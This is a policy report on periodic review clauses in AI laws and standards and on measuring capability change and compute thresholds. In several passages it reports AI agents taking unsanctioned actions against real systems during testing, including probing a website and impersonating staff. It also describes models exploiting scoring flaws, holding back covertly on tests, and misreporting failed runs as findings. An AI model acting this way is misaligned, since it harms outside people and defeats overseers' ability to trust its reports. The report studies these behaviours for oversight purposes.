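# Mandatory Periodic Review of AI Governance Frameworks

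## What is a mandatory periodic review, and which AI rules have one?

In a mandatory periodic review, someone must reassess a set of rules by a fixed date or at fixed intervals, whether or not anybody has complained about them. Many recent AI laws, technical standards, codes of practice and company safety policies, collectively called frameworks, require one.

Mandatory review exists because AI keeps changing after legislators have written their beliefs about it into law. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), describes AI as a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track", and regards mandatory disclosure by developers as the right place for lawmakers to start. Disclosure laws reduce the problem but don't remove it, because they still have to specify which developers must disclose. California, New York and Illinois all chose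 developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. The three laws call the models above it frontier models, a term for general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The threshold depends on a technical assumption, meaning a belief about what AI can do, cost or require that underlies a provision. Here the belief is roughly that the most dangerous models will be the ones that took the most computation to train. If that stops being true, the laws as written will cover the wrong models.

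A framework can also fall behind by omission. When the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, the list of banned practices in Article 5 did not mention systems that make fake nude images of real people without their consent. Such systems came into wide use, and in July 2026 EU legislators added a ban, which applies from 2 December 2026. They cited technological and societal developments since 2024 as the reason in their amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full. Some omissions are harder to notice. A blind spot is a harm, actor, activity or affected group that a framework does not cover and that does not show up in its routine data.

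A review clause requires someone to reassess a framework by a set date or at set intervals. If nobody acts, the rule stays in force, whereas a rule with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. None of the AI frameworks compared below has a sunset clause. The closest equivalent is the time limit on most of the European Commission's powers under the AI Act to adopt delegated acts, which are measures that change specified parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. These powers run for five years from 1 August 2024, then renew automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end of the first period.

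A trigger is an event or measurement that requires a review before the next scheduled date. So far, triggers in AI law apply mostly to companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large developer to publish a safety framework, which is its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. The framework must describe any criteria that trigger updates to it. The Act's duties for state officials follow only a schedule, as do officials' duties under the California and EU laws, though officials may act sooner.

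### Compliance, effectiveness and fit

Reviewers can assess compliance (whether people obey a rule), effectiveness (whether the rule works) and fit (whether it still suits the technology). A good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the others.

Illinois shows why it is worth distinguishing them. From January 2028, every large frontier developer there must hire an independent auditor once a year. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), no other US state requires this. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on company safety frameworks, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor has no duty to consider whether the law's definitions still cover the right models, and would be badly placed to do so, because developers outside those definitions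 are not audited. A developer is exempt if its model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, or if its group earned $500 million or less in the previous year. Every audit could therefore find full compliance even if the law did not cover the most dangerous model on the market.

Evidence on effectiveness comes mainly from incidents. All three states require officials to publish anonymised, aggregated information about "critical safety incidents". This information is weak evidence on its own, because a fall in reported incidents could mean that models are safer or that developers are less candid.

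Under California's SB 53, three yearly reports begin in January 2027. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the state's emergency services office will report on safety incidents, and the Attorney General will report on reports made by employees. The California Department of Technology will report on whether three of the law's definitions still reflect the state of the technology. This last requirement is the narrowest of the American review clauses and the only one that explicitly calls for checking whether the law still fits the technology.

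### The main review clauses

The clauses differ most in how much ground the reviewer must cover, and least in how much the reviewer can do about it.

| Framework | Interval | Reviewer | What the reviewer must examine | What the reviewer may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 112(1) | Yearly since August 2024 | European Commission | Whether to amend the list of high-risk uses (Annex III) and the list of bans (Article 5) | High-risk uses within existing areas, by delegated act; for bans, it can only propose legislation |
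| EU AI Act, Article 112(2) | By 2 August 2028, then every four years | European Commission | New or wider areas in Annex III; the list of systems with transparency duties; supervision | Nothing directly; it proposes amendments |
| EU AI Act, Article 112(3) | By 2 August 2029, then every four years | European Commission | The whole Act, including enforcement and a possible EU agency | Nothing directly; it proposes amendments |
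| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | "Regularly" | European Commission and the AI Board of member states | Whether the code covers the Act's duties on model providers and achieves its objectives | Nothing directly; the Commission publishes its assessment |
| California SB 53 | Yearly, first by 1 January 2027 | Department of Technology | Three definitions that decide whom the law covers | Nothing; it makes recommendations to the Legislature |
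| New York RAISE Act | Yearly from January 2028 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety incidents; any updates the Act needs | Regulations under the Act; for the Act itself, it makes recommendations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly, first by 1 January 2029 | Emergency management agency, consulting the Attorney General | Safety incidents; relevant developments; updates to the Act, "if any" | Nothing; it makes recommendations to the General Assembly and Governor |
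| Company safety frameworks under the three state laws | At least yearly | The developer | Its own policy | The policy |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | "Planned intervals" that the organisation chooses | The organisation's top management | Whether its system for managing AI is still suitable, adequate and effective | The management system |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Regularly, with a formal review by 2028 | NIST | The framework's content and usefulness | The framework |

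The American state clauses were negotiated, and some older descriptions of them are wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that earlier drafts of the California bill would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions by regulation. The final law leaves every change to the Legislature. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the original article, so a summary from 2025 may describe provisions that never took effect.

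The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that, under the final version, the new office must send its first report, with any recommended updates, to the Governor and Legislature in January 2028. The New York Law Journal (2025) had described these reports as annual. The office can also issue regulations to carry out the Act, including further reporting requirements, which gives it more room to act on its own findings than the reviewers in California and Illinois have.

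The yearly duty on developers is looser than some summaries suggest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as a requirement to update the company's policy at least once a year, and Wiley describes New York's in the same way. The Illinois statute requires a large developer to review its policy yearly and update it "as appropriate", so the developer can complete the review without changing the policy. If it does make a material change, it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Unusually, Illinois will also have an outsider check whether the review happened, because the yearly audit covers the section that contains this duty.

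The EU code of practice is a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. The 2026 amendment rewrote the duty to review the code but still set no interval. By contrast, the code's safety and security chapter requires the companies that sign it to reassess their safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those frameworks. They must also consider how they expect people to use their models over the following 12 months, a forward-looking element that few review duties in AI governance have.

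ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework are voluntary too, so their review duties bind only organisations that adopt them. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in 2023, for how an organisation manages its AI systems. It requires senior managers to review how those systems are managed but lets them choose the interval. ISO also re-examines each of its published standards at least every five years, so ISO/IEC 42001 is due for its first check in 2028. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also published its framework in 2023 and committed to a formal review, with outside input, no later than 2028. The EU's main reports and New York's first one are due that year as well, so many of the world's AI rules will be reassessed at about the same time.

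### How Article 112 works

Article 112 of the EU AI Act is the most elaborate of these clauses. The amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, changed the articles on either side of it but not Article 112 itself, so the text in the European Commission's *Article 112* is still the law.

The Commission must assess once a year whether to amend the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the list of prohibited practices in Article 5, and must send its findings to the Parliament and the Council. The Omnibus cites this duty in explaining its new bans. The duty lasts as long as the Commission's delegated powers under Article 97. Since July 2026, that article has contained two five-year periods, one starting in August 2024 and another, for two new powers, starting in July 2026. The power to amend Annex III falls under the earlier period, so the yearly assessments most likely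 run until the summer of 2029, or longer if the power renews automatically.

Most of the larger tasks are due by 2 August 2028. By then the Commission must report on whether Annex III needs new or wider areas, whether more kinds of system need transparency duties, and how to make supervision more effective. It must pay specific attention to the resources of national authorities, the fines that member states have imposed, the technical standards adopted so far, and the number of companies entering the market. By the same date it must also evaluate the powers of the AI Office (its own enforcement body for the Act), progress on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models, and voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk. The evaluation of the codes must be repeated every three years and that of the energy standards every four, but the AI Office evaluation does not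 have to be repeated. The Commission must evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, and carry out a single assessment of enforcement by August 2031.

Two features of this schedule affect whether its reviews can identify outdated rules. First, paragraph 10 requires the Commission to take developments in technology into account when it proposes amendments, but none of the dated reports has to cover them. The items those reports must cover mostly concern enforcement. Second, apart from the work on energy standards, no scheduled report has to examine the obligations on general-purpose models until the evaluation of the whole Act in 2029.

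The other is an unintended result of the Omnibus. Legislators postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, but did not move the reviews. The Commission had expected two years of experience with the Annex III rules before its 2028 reports and will now have eight months. For AI in regulated products it will have none, because the duties begin on the day the reports are due. The 2028 reports are therefore unlikely to be able to judge whether the high-risk rules work. They could still judge whether those rules fit the technology, which requires evidence about AI more than evidence about enforcement, but Article 112 does not direct the Commission to focus on that question.

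### How few clauses require a search for what is missing

Most of these clauses start from existing text, and California's is the clearest example. It requires review of three definitions, "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which together determine who must comply. It does not require review of the definition of "catastrophic risk", which determines which harms the law covers. The Department of Technology could therefore fulfill its duty every year without considering whether the law leaves out a kind of harm.

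Illinois and New York let their agencies recommend any update, including covering something new, and the Illinois agency must also report developments relevant to the Act's purposes. But the words "if any" allow an agency to recommend nothing, and neither state requires a search for new things to cover. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, a related bill, would have followed California's narrower approach by directing a state department to review "definitions and standards". An open duty can cover more, but officials with little time can satisfy it with a sentence, whereas a narrow duty at least produces an answer every year.

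Incident data will not fill the gap, because each law also defines what counts as an incident. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. Under the Illinois definitions, a developer would not have to report similar behavior by its model if nobody was harmed and the model had not deceived the developer, so an agency that relied on those reports would not learn of it. Illinois also lets members of the public report incidents, which helps a little, but they too must explain why an event meets the statutory definition.

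Article 112 comes closer than the state laws to requiring a full search for omissions. The Commission must consider new areas for Annex III and new prohibitions, and the AI Office must develop an "objective and participative" method for deciding which new systems belong on the Act's lists, though it has no deadline. But these duties cover only omissions that would fit on one of the Act's existing lists. The review of the EU code of practice also checks for omissions, since the Commission must assess whether the code covers every duty the Act places on model providers. The review compares the code only with the Act, so an issue missing from both would not affect the result.

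Schwab and colleagues conducted a wider search. They went through the rules of twenty jurisdictions provision by provision in four areas of governance, including risk assessment before release and the reporting of serious incidents. Where they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no rule on a point, they recorded the absence as a finding. They found that no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU places a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. None of the clauses in the table requires its reviewer to record such absences.

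## What should a review measure about changes in AI capability?

To find out whether a framework still fits AI, reviewers have to compare what its drafters believed about the technology with what it does now. Drafters rarely write those beliefs down, so reviewers usually have to reconstruct them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. The report presents SB 53 mainly as a way to produce the missing evidence. But a legislature can't work out which clauses to change from general evidence about AI, so someone has to connect each measurement to a provision.

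### From a provision to a measurement

One workable procedure has four steps. Reviewers first write down the technical assumption behind each provision in a form that could turn out to be false, such as "a trained employee can spot a serious error before it takes effect." A statement like "AI is advancing quickly" is too vague to test. They then choose a capability indicator, a measurement they can use to judge whether the assumption still holds. Next, they set the value at which they will count the assumption as having failed. They measure the indicator only after setting that value.

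Setting the value before measuring matters because every AI test has some peculiarity that a defender of the rule can later cite to dispute the result and an opponent can overlook. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, similarly proposes that public bodies monitor capabilities continuously and fix "if-then" triggers in advance, so that stricter controls start automatically when a given capability or pattern of incidents appears. Xavier has not tested the scheme, and automatic controls go further than a review needs to. Reviewers can report that an assumption has failed and leave the remedy to whoever has the power to change the rule.

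When a measurement is inconclusive, reviewers should report that as a finding, because it is a reason to commission better tests and because readers may mistake silence for approval.

The table applies the first three steps to three common kinds of provision. The failure values are illustrative because none of the laws discussed here sets any.

| Provision | Technical assumption | Capability indicator | The assumption fails if |
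|---|---|---|---|
| People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively (EU AI Act, Article 14) | A person can follow the system's work well enough to catch serious errors | Share of planted errors that trained overseers catch in normal working time | Overseers miss more than one serious error in ten |
| Developers must assess a model's risks before releasing it | A model cannot cause serious harm to outsiders before release | Incidents during testing or internal use; how much work unreleased models do | Investigators confirm one serious incident |
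| Only a few large developers have duties | Only those companies can reach a dangerous level of capability | Lag of open-weight models; cost of a fixed capability | An open-weight model reaches the level that worried legislators |

### The indicators and their current values

Benchmarks, the most plentiful indicator, are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets reviewers compare models from different companies and years. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, but a single scale hides differences between fields. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A review of a rule about automated coding would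 rank the two models wrongly if it used the overall figure.

Index values can also change while the models stay the same. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave those same two models overall scores of 169 and 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, and in November Epoch changed the statistical method behind the index. A failure value of "170 points" therefore means little unless reviewers specify which version of the index they mean.

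ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, shows most clearly how fast benchmark results can change. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the best models scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 99.9% for that model. Older models were tested with a different setup, a problem discussed below, but no setup explains a rise of that size.

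The length of task that an AI agent can complete is easier to relate to ordinary work. The nonprofit evaluator METR pays skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred software tasks and, for most of them, takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a human expert needs, the curve has roughly the form

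P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β reflects how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so METR calls *h* the 50% time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run alone. An agent's chance of success can also differ from 50% on individual tasks as long as its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor therefore can't tell from a task's length whether it needs checking. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most jobs.

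The longest horizons are also the least reliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account of METR's data, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and it has not measured every important model since. After enlarging its set of tasks, METR (2026) lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Over a year, 165 days implies less than fivefold growth, and 131 days implies roughly sevenfold growth. The difference comes entirely from how METR measured, so a review that projects the trend should give a range.

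The cost of a fixed capability affects who can use it, and estimates of how fast that cost falls differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found yearly falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance, and another that found falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on a different one. Reviewers should therefore measure the cost of the specific capability that a provision concerns. These figures cover only the cost of running a model, and training one may remain too expensive for nearly everybody.

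Open-weight models are models whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Their lag is the time since the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, had the same score. The latest estimates vary by field and by who did the measuring:

| Field | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 4 months on average since January 2026 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
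| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | UK AI Security Institute (AISI), July 2026 |

Epoch AI published the overall figure separately, and its other two figures appear in *Open-weight models*. The two cybersecurity estimates come from different tests and different models, so the later one does not show that the gap has widened. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap narrowed in AISI's own tests, where it had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of Epoch's cybersecurity scores depend on only a few tests.

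A lag in months can also make a large difference in ability look small. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it was released, but was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. AISI placed the same model four to seven months behind. Both assessments can be right if models improve a lot in a few months.

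How AI companies use their own models is harder to observe. *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (Linford, 2026), a newsletter, reports in a headline that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's new code. The figure indicates heavy use, but it comes from Anthropic itself, and lines of code are a poor guide to how much a model decides. A reviewer would learn more by asking which systems unreleased models can reach, what they may do without a person's approval, and how much of their work people check.

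Incidents are the only one of these indicators that directly captures harm. But they reflect use as well as capability, so the count can double because twice as many people use the same model. Xavier, drawing on OECD work, treats counts of incidents in the media as an early warning and cautions that press attention varies a lot by subject and over time. Reviewers can learn more from a careful account of a single event than from a trend line, because the account may show that something they believed impossible has happened.

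### How measurements mislead

AISI's cyber tests, whose results came out in December 2026, illustrate several of the usual problems. The institute built a simulated company network with sound defenses and no deliberate weakness, and tested whether models could find their own way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the work took five months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute's head had expected the test to last much longer.

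A test that the best models always pass is saturated, and its scores can't distinguish a model that barely passes from one that could do far more. This has happened in mathematics, where OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. A review should treat such results as a lower bound on capability. It can also record the cost of successful runs, which still separates two models that score alike on AISI's network. The median successful run there cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

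The same tests might make AI look more dangerous than it is in practice. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public can do with the models. The test network also had no active defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Which results reviewers need depends on the provision under review. A rule about the dangers of a stolen model calls for results without safeguards, while a rule about public access calls for results both with and without them.

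#### Questions seen in training

If a model's training data included the test questions, its score partly reflects memory. Players have written about the strategy game Slay the Spire online for nearly a decade, so Epoch's researchers checked for this effect by having models play the sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting and 17% at the original's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but memory of the old game cannot account for all of the model's skill.

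Reviewers can copy the method by adding fresh tasks that resemble the public ones and checking whether scores drop. METR keeps some of its tasks private for a similar reason, and will run them only through providers that agree not to retain the data. Reviewers should also check whether the benchmark itself is sound. When Epoch examined eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

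#### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better instructions, tools and computing budgets. If testers do it badly, their results reflect the test setup rather than the model's capability. MindStudio, a software vendor, points out that OpenAI's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from an adapted setup that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, and that OpenAI compared it with older models' results under less favorable conditions. In November the ARC Prize organization published both kinds of result for GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup. Whether Astra looks stronger than Fable therefore depends on which Astra result is used.

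A review should measure capability with both a standard setup and the best available setup. The standard setup is better for following change over time, because it stays the same. The best available setup is better for judging whether an assumption has failed, because people who want results from a model will use it. Mixing results from the two makes trends hard to interpret. For example, the Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best result of 15.8%, up from 2.5% when the index began. But the newer models also had better supporting software, so a reader cannot tell from those two figures how much of the rise is due to the models.

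Models also sometimes score too high by exploiting flaws in the scoring. METR's staff check suspicious runs by hand. According to Metavert, they judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate on tasks longer than eight hours. Automatic scores for long tasks therefore deserve little trust unless someone has checked the runs.

#### Covert underperformance

A model may also hold back on a test without disclosing it, and a tester who sees only the score cannot tell whether the model held back or was unable to do the task.

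A legitimate success proves that a model can do something, but a failure is only weak evidence that it can't. To check a failure, reviewers can give the same task under several descriptions and compare test results with how the model performs in everyday use. If the scores differ by more than chance, the higher one is the better estimate of ability. Rules that assume a model can't do something therefore need more testing than rules that assume it can.

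#### The gap between benchmarks and real work

Benchmarks can also make AI seem readier than it is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons. Benchmark designers often aim to separate new models from old ones and don't compare them with people. They also favor tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train models to do well on the benchmarks.

Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, with about as much context as a new employee would have. Staff graded the output as they would a colleague's. In October 2026, the best models met 65% of the criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece. Hong (2026) repeated the test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none of six newer models met the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points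 below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index.

A researcher at Epoch AI first proposed, in its newsletter, regularly testing AI on tasks that people do at work. A regulator could do this with the tasks its framework covers. If the framework governs AI that screens job applications, the test should have AI screen job applications and experienced recruiters grade the results. This would be slow and require some subjective judgment. Also, 11 tasks at one research group are too few to support conclusions about office work in general. The regulator's test would still be closer to what the framework governs than any public benchmark.

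How often a model must succeed to undermine a provision's assumptions also depends on the provision. An employer who wants to replace an employee needs a model that succeeds nearly every time, but an attacker can fail at nine targets and profit from the tenth. The same 15% success rate could therefore refute an assumption that AI can't carry out a kind of attack, yet be consistent with an assumption that people still do most of some kind of work.

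### The three provisions

#### Human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. No benchmark measures this, because it is the overseer's ability that matters. A review can test this ability directly by putting errors of known severity into a sample of real cases, mixing those cases into overseers' normal work so that they aren't unusually alert, and counting how many errors they catch.

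Until somebody directly tests how well supervisors can check agents' work, reviewers have only indirect evidence. METR finds that agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At a horizon of 12 hours, checking an agent's work by redoing it would take a supervisor a day and a half of work per task, so supervisors will mostly read the result and look for signs of trouble. Those signs can be hard to see. In one of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in its own experiment, and 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A supervisor who read only the conclusions could easily have accepted them.

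People can also get worse at judging AI output as AI improves, even if their own skills stay the same. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a December 2026 finding that US adults correctly identified images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 54% of the time, close to chance. Judging images is a different skill from supervising a system, so this is only an analogy.

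On this evidence, the assumption behind Article 14 probably still holds for systems that produce short decisions with a visible basis that an overseer can check against the file. Nobody knows whether it holds for agents that carry out long pieces of work, and the review should say so and recommend planted-error trials. It should also assess the assumption separately for each type of system, since a single verdict would be wrong for some of them.

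#### Assessment before release

Several AI incidents during testing were serious or close to it. One serious case is enough to refute the assumption that danger starts at release, which is the assumption that best supports a duty to assess models before release. In July 2026, AISI disclosed nineteen cases of unsanctioned action during testing. In October, during another organization's safety evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. They reached no private data, so a strict reviewer might not count the incident as serious, but the people affected were outside the test and had not agreed to take part.

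According to Constantin, AISI ran cyber tests on an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. A model able to break into a well-defended network therefore existed inside the company before the public could use it. The short interval also left little time to act on the results. METR says its evaluations take at least one to two weeks.

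Reviewers should find that frameworks can no longer assume risk begins at release. Assessment before release remains useful because release exposes many more people to a model, but a framework that starts there misses the earlier period when developers use the model internally and harm can already occur. California's law covers part of that period by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

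#### Duties for a few large developers

Here the finding depends heavily on the failure value. On Epoch's cybersecurity index in October 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, scored 160. GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157; Claude Mythos Preview, from April, scored 165; and the leading closed models scored 171. The assumption had therefore failed if legislators were worried about abilities at the level of GPT-5.4, but it still held, by five points, if they were worried about abilities at the level of Claude Mythos Preview. If the lag stays at six to seven months, open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, in about March or April 2027.

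An index score is a rough substitute for the ability a rule addresses, so reviewers should also look for direct demonstrations. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each, a price that a great many people can afford.

The assumption that "only a few companies can reach this capability" is also ambiguous. It could mean that only a few can train such a model, or that only a few control who uses it. The evidence on open-weight models counts against the claim about control but largely not against the claim about training, because an open-weight model may have thousands of users and a single developer. If many more companies could train dangerous models, a legislature could extend the duties to them, perhaps by changing the compute threshold. But if anyone can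 download a dangerous model, adding developers to the law will do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

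## How does a computing-power threshold go out of date, and how can a review correct it?

Reviewers can test a compute threshold more easily than most provisions, because legislators stated its technical assumption as a number. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California, New York and Illinois use a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶.

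Computation can stand in for capability because the two tend to rise together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that more computation lets developers train larger models on more data, which improves performance across many tasks. Computation is also practical to use because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will need before it starts, when there is no model to test yet.

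The specific numbers have weaker support. The Biden administration first used 10²⁶ in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says neither figure has a strong technical basis.

### Too many models above the line

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the median projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The range is wide. For 2030, the conservative scenario has 61 models and the aggressive one 528. These figures cover only publicly known, notable models, and Epoch counts a base model once however many versions its developer later makes from it.

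Early evidence suggests that the number of models above the threshold grew more slowly at first than Epoch forecast. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above it, while Epoch's median forecast was 10 by the start of 2026. Developers now publish less about their training, so any such count may be too low.

A higher threshold also goes out of date quickly. In Epoch's median projection, models above 10²⁷ appear only about a year later than models above 10²⁶, and more than 100 models exceed 10²⁷ by 2030. This is because the largest training runs keep growing, and the *International AI Safety Report* estimates that they grow about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold equal to the largest run in the world is only 4% of the largest run two years later.

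GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations by the end of 2028.

The Center for Data Innovation considers the growing number of models above the threshold a failure, and describes over-inclusion as a tax on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. But a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2030 will probably be more capable than Grok 3 was, because training methods keep improving. If the first model over the threshold was dangerous enough to regulate, the two-hundredth probably is too. The growing count is a problem if legislators meant to cover only the few leading models, or if they set the threshold too low to begin with. A review has to determine which of these problems it is dealing with before it can recommend a new number.

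Model counts also overstate the burden in the American states. A few large companies will train many of those 200 models, and the $500 million revenue test exempts smaller developers from the strictest duties. Article 51 of the EU Act has no revenue test, so covering too many models matters more there.

### Capable models below the line

The opposite failure is harder to see, because a developer below the threshold has no duty to report anything. It comes mainly from efficiency. If the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a capability that once took *C* operations takes

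*C* / *r*^*t*

If *r* is 3, the older standard estimate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁶ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, two years later. That is far below the American threshold and about to drop below the European one.

That estimate is now out of date. It rests on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10× per year once later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports rates of 16× to 60× among models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the results are averaged, and expects about 20× for the following year.

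| Yearly efficiency gain | Where it comes from | Operations needed after two years | Time until the capability falls below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 3× | Older standard estimate | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| 20× | MIRI's expectation | 2.5 × 10²³ | 9 months |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

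All of these rates are uncertain. Developers rarely disclose how much computation they used, so researchers have to fit trends to a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models directly and also finds a median of about 10, but its individual results range from 2 to 400, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

The smallest numbers in the table assume a constant rate of progress, which probably exaggerates how far the computing requirement can fall. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the savings from better methods depended heavily on the size of the training run. Most of the gain came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saves much more in large runs than in small ones. In a run of only 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of progress might cut the computation needed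 by a factor of 20. However, the experiments left out better training data, which may account for much of the recent progress, and the largest was about a hundred million times smaller than a run at the American threshold.

Newer evidence suggests faster progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed 13 OpenAI models and found that their errors in predicting unseen code have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. We can't tell from a trend over time how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs. If much of it came from better methods, the rates in the table are too low.

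A reviewer can find that the threshold has loosened considerably without settling how fast efficiency is improving. Three years have passed since the executive order. Even on the cautious estimate that efficiency doubles each year, a capability that would have taken 10²⁶ operations in 2023 now takes an eighth as many. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, it takes a thousandth as many.

#### Distilled and modified models

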